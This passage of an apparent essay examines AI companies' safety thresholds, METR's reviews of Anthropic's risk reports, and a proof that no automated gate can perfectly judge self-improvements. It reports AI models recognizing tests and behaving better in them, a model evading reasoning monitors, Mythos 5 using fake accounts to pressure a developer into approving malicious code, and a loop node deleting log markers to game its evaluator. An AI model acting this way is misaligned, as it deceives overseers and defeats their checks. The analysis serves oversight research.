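| July 8, 2026 | It excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress |

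Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The precaution was sensible because a mistaken release could lead to many deaths, while unnecessary restrictions would mostly inconvenience some biologists.

Under the wording changed in July 2026, AI can double the speed of AI progress without crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old pace. Anthropic's reason for not counting this case is that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The new wording is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of how much a company depends on its models, which matters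 for the risk of sabotage.

### Tests that models outgrew

A capability test can rule out danger only while models still fail it. Once they pass, the test can't show whether they have just reached the dangerous level, have gone far beyond it, or took a test that was too easy for a pass to indicate real danger.

By February 2026, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6*, most of the automated tests for AI research had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. None of the 16 participants thought better tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

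The survey had only 16 respondents. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought such a replacement possible, a random sample of that size would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also worked for a company that would face extra obligations if they said yes. But they knew the work far better than any benchmark's designers, so the survey was worth doing, though it shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

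Anthropic responded by publishing written arguments about risk that outsiders could criticize. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already tried this, with an internal review and one by METR, the organization that had maintainers grade agents' code. METR also reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

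New measurements haven't settled the matter. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares two of them from the August 2026 report. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out some general skills. If so, a general index is a poor guide to the ability that matters for this threshold.

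Outside evaluators have the same trouble. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In its example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and 3 times as much algorithmic efficiency, or 9 times as much "effective" compute. A year at double speed brings 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

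Researchers have to speed up far more than twofold to achieve this. If computing power still grows 3 times, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that new algorithms also require experiments, which use scarce computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the speed-up needed today at roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

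In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so they may share blind spots with the models they rated. A constant bias in the ratings could distort the 26% figure, but it would not easily explain such a steep rise.

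In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's report was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

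The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless here. In Anthropic's example, these values correspond to 76 and 81 times as much effective compute in a year. METR's later estimate was also about 2, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3, which would mean 17 to 729 times as much effective compute in a year. With this much uncertainty, a threshold of exactly 2 can't be applied as a fixed rule, so someone has to make a judgment.

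METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thought the published evidence from October showed that Anthropic had now crossed it.

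On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. On October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a big acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Anthropic based the November decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it judged that this model had not met the threshold.

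Basing the decision on forecasts makes sense because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but outsiders can't check those forecasts. It's also unclear what the decision requires of Anthropic. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, and Anthropic hasn't named such a model.

### Should a company be able to move its own bar?

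Some early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic originally planned stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It concluded that this ability didn't call for ASL-3. Keeping the threshold would have diverted work from more serious dangers.

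The February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend on these grounds, because it changed what Anthropic had to do as well as what it measured. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also defended the changes as necessary flexibility. The argument about competitors may be right, but a company could use it to drop almost any expensive safeguard.

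Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim was to push companies to build protections in time. A company has a strong reason to do so if it can't train a model safely without them, but that pressure weakens when it can go ahead anyway. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

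Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he expects them to find reasons to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should honour the threshold even then and accept some real disadvantages, because a commitment is of little use if it binds a company only when the company still agrees with it.

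The dates give some support to this worry. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement eight days before it activated ASL-3. It replaced its unilateral commitments two weeks after reporting that the research threshold had become hard to rule out. It narrowed that threshold again a week before July 15, the date for which METR found a crossing plausible.

This doesn't prove a bad motive, because people usually discover the flaws in a definition when they have to apply it to a borderline case. Anthropic also later declared the research threshold met, when it could probably have delayed by waiting for more data. However, the declaration had milder consequences for the company than it would have had under a policy that required a halt. A simple precaution would be to publish each decision under both the old and the new wording whenever a threshold has changed within the past year, so that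 readers could see whether the revision changed the result.

### Biology judgments and the delays of November 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for known types of biological weapons, which calls for ASL-3 safeguards. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new types.

Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. He had also worried that the threshold's new wording, from May, covers only models that can replace scarce experts. A model that made many average scientists slightly better at such work might add to the danger without replacing anyone.

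On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced three steps by Anthropic:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development.
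- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the policy didn't require it. A company can be more cautious than its written rules require, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. The training delay's direct effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. The pause on releases is closer to a real gate, since Anthropic is holding the models back until a specific safeguard, its filters, improves. But others could check that the filters had improved enough only if Anthropic published a pass mark for them.

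### METR's review of the sabotage risk

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe unnoticed. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

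They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic deserves some credit for not vetoing or redacting the review, though it could have done either. METR's criticism matters more than its agreement because an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic will then need convincing evidence about how its models behave, and METR found its evidence on this inadequate.

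### Models that recognize a test

A model that can recognize tests may behave better in them than in real use. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks but recognizes nine out of ten tests and breaks no rules in those. Over 1,000 tests, it will break rules about 10 times, or 1% of the time. A model that breaks rules in 1% of real tasks, and behaves the same way in tests, would get the same result. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the two models the company has.

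The same problem affects comparisons between versions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or a better ability to recognize an evaluation.

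OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Developers often look in this reasoning for evidence that a model has recognized a test, so such evasion weakens one of the main alternatives to watching behaviour.

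Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this kind of awareness as a limitation because it may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them much more, especially if the model is dangerous, since it would then have the most to gain from hiding that.

Training can cause a similar problem without deliberate deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. In improvement-loop terms, those benchmarks may have become part of the selection set.

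More realistic tests should help. Monitored trials inside the company should too, because a model doing ordinary work has fewer signs that it is being tested. Neither can prove that a model would behave well in a rare situation where it had a lot to gain by behaving badly.

### OpenAI's framework and outside auditors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets similar conditions for release. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A model can reach Critical for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Anthropic's test of a doubled pace should give an earlier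 warning, but OpenAI attached a firmer requirement to its threshold. OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken these requirements too.

Both companies apply their rules to themselves, which makes outside review important. Akinai (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since October 2026, six METR staff members have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions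 but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is also too close to the company, since some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and it works in a building that hosts some of their employees. METR itself discloses these ties. Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR's reviews are worth having, since it has published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, but it can't stop a release.

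Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 as part of voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to check against.

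## What an automated gate cannot guarantee: a proof

Most of the gates described so far failed for fixable reasons, such as noisy scores, a biased judge or a missing test. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate can avoid all mistakes if it has to handle every possible program. The paper also shows how a system can get steadily worse even if its gate is always right about the score it measures.

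### Soundness and completeness

In the model, the incumbent and the candidate are computer programs. The gate is a third program that reads the other two, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the candidate. The true score represents what the developers want. It may be impossible to compute, because a program's quality can depend on what it does over unlimited time.

A gate is sound if it makes no false acceptances, meaning every candidate it accepts has a higher true score than the incumbent. It is complete if it misses no improvements, meaning it accepts every candidate with a higher true score than the incumbent. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

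Moser and colleagues use a simple true score in their proof. A program run on the input 0 scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

Even this score can be very hard to determine. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program checks these even numbers one by one and outputs 1 if it finds an exception. Its score is 1 if the conjecture is false and 0 if it is true, so a gate would have to settle the conjecture to score the program correctly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran a similar program that takes a forbidden action if it finds an exception. It passed a million-step test, but it could still find an exception later.

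### The candidate that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have a gate V that is both sound and complete. Let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so its true score is 0. Moser and colleagues construct a candidate q that works like this:

1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on its own code.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

In symbols, with V(p, q) = 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", the candidate's output is

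q(0) = 1 − V(p, q).

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than the incumbent, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The gate always finishes, so one of these must happen, and no gate can be both sound and complete.

In Step 1, q needs its own complete code. It can't simply contain a copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on forever. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) shows that a program can still refer to its own code. If a procedure f turns the code e of any program into a new program f(e), then for some e, the programs e and f(e) behave in exactly the same way.

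Here the recipe turns any code e into a program that runs the gate on e and does the opposite of the verdict. The theorem guarantees that some program q behaves like the program the recipe makes from q, so q does the opposite of the gate's verdict on q. Programmers use the same idea to write quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine stores part of its text as data and uses that data to rebuild the full text.

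The proof depends on the gate always finishing. With this incumbent, a gate could run each candidate and accept those that output 1. Such a gate would never accept a bad candidate and would eventually accept every good one. But if a candidate ran forever, the gate would too, and the loop would never get an answer. Given q, this gate would run q, which would run the gate, which would run q again, without end.

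### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues also prove that no search program can always find an improvement when the proposals contain one, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the proposals. Such a search program would have been enough for a loop, even without a correct verdict on every candidate.

In their construction, the proposals are a candidate q followed by endless copies of the incumbent. When q runs, it runs the search program on these same proposals, then outputs 0 if the search picks q and 1 otherwise. So if the search picks q or one of the copies, it has picked a program no better than the incumbent. If the search reports that there is no improvement, it has missed q, which outputs 1 in that case.

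A gate that tosses coins also can't guarantee at least a two-thirds chance of the right verdict on every candidate. If it could, another program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, work out which verdict was more likely, and return that verdict every time. This program would be sound and complete, which the first proof rules out. Statistical gates such as PACE don't contradict the theorem, because they limit only false acceptances, and only on scores that a finite test can measure. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) derives a separate, statistical limit on gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe.

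A developer could hide the gate's code so that nobody can build q from it. This is a reasonable precaution, but q still exists, and a proposer can gradually learn to predict the gate from its verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program. Human oversight might therefore do better, but the theorem gives no evidence that it will.

The impossibility is not very surprising. Moser and colleagues write that their tools are classical and that the result about gates is close to Rice's theorem (1953). By that theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, a property of their behaviour that some have and others lack. Being better than a given incumbent is usually such a property. A few months earlier, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) had proved in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general.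 Moser and colleagues add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, the result about searching, and an account of which restrictions make correct decisions possible again. A Lean version accompanies the proofs of their three main theorems.

### What a time limit restores

Real loops stop a test after a fixed time and consider a limited number of candidates. Moser and colleagues describe a simple procedure for these conditions. It runs the incumbent and each candidate for at most T steps, counts any unfinished run as a failure, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. It also limits the time for generating each proposal, since a faulty proposer could otherwise run forever. They show that the procedure always finishes, returns only candidates that improve the time-limited score, and finds such a candidate if the proposals include one.

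The self-referential trick fails here because the gate needs T steps to test q. If q runs the gate inside itself, q can't finish within T steps, so the gate correctly gives it a time-limited score of 0. That score is easier to decide than the true score. But when the gate's run inside q later returns a rejection, q outputs 1, so by the true score the gate has missed an improvement.

Reading the code instead of running it cannot reliably answer even this easier question quickly. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always correctly decides whether a program takes a forbidden action within T steps must itself take roughly T steps on some programs. He tried eight checkers, each against a program built to do the opposite of its verdict, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time,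 including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Exact scores also require a test environment that a computer can simulate completely. For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, Moser and colleagues assume a fixed number of turns, a finite list of possible actions and observations, and known probabilities for what happens next. A support assistant that talks to real customers doesn't meet these conditions, so its team has to estimate scores from samples, with some sampling error.

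### How every accepted step can make things worse

The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and the true score can move the other way. Suppose a coding agent has 100 tasks and the gate allows ten minutes for each. The developers would be happy with a correct solution that took an hour. The first version solves 60 tasks in time and another 30 late. Each edit then speeds up two of the late solutions but breaks three others:

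| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 87 |
| 2 | 64 | 20 | 16 | 84 |
| 3 | 66 | 15 | 19 | 81 |
| 4 | 68 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| 5 | 70 | 5 | 25 | 75 |

The gate accepts all five edits, and the measured score rises by 10 points while the true score falls by 15. Moser and colleagues prove that such a sequence exists for any even number of tasks. In their version, the first program solves every task late, and each update speeds up one solution and breaks another. With 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k.

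This requires no self-reference, noise or attempt to cheat. A significance test wouldn't help, because the rise in the measured score is real. Held-out tasks with the same ten-minute limit would probably show the same rise. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If the team retested every version with a two-hour limit, it would see the fall from 90 to 75. It should compare each version with the starting one, as Hamm and Zhang do, because a single edit loses only three tasks. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

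The damage from this kind of drift is limited. A task solved in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never be lower than the measured one. In the example, the agent starts by solving 60 tasks in time, and it can't end up solving fewer in time as long as the gate rejects every drop in the measured score. A judge that rewards flattery doesn't limit the damage in this way, because a flattering answer can earn points without helping anyone.

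The time limit may also be part of what the developers want. If customers leave after ten minutes, a solution that takes an hour is of little use to them, so the edits in the table are real improvements. Drift matters most when a team has shortened its tests only to save money.

### How much this matters in practice

By the impossibility theorems, every gate fails on at least one candidate, but such failures may be rare. Pérez-Acle used 2.2 million random programs to measure how often a related problem arises by chance. Only 1.6% of the programs ever took a forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length.

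These rates are probably too optimistic for an improvement loop, where candidates survive by passing the gate. But the actual failures in these loops don't look much like q. When node 114 deleted the markers from its log, the change would have been bad whether or not the gate accepted it. A better check could have caught it, whereas no check can give the right verdict on q. The construction therefore only loosely resembles evaluator hacking, though Moser and colleagues call it the formal counterpart.

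A gate can also avoid the theorem by giving up completeness. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proof, is sound if its assumptions are true. It has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many. Missing some of them is harmless. A loop that rejects q, for instance, loses nothing its developers would want. In practice, it is more serious to miss ordinary improvements that nobody knows how to prove.

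Sound but incomplete gates work well where useful proofs are easy to find. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's core. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones. A developer whose program is rejected can often rewrite it in a form the verifier accepts.

Another option is to restrict the systems themselves. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from parts with proven properties and making sure it always stops. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so in principle a program could check its answer to every possible input. However, a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to check. The paper therefore suggests checking each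 output as the system runs and replacing any bad one with a safe default. This is practical if someone can write a reliable check, which is hard for open-ended answers.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one fixed system doesn't cover what the system will become after it modifies itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. That is right for systems that may change in arbitrary ways, but a loop can restrict which changes it allows. If it accepts a change only when it can prove that the change preserves a safety property, the system can keep changing without losing that property. The loop will, however, reject some changes that are both safe and useful.
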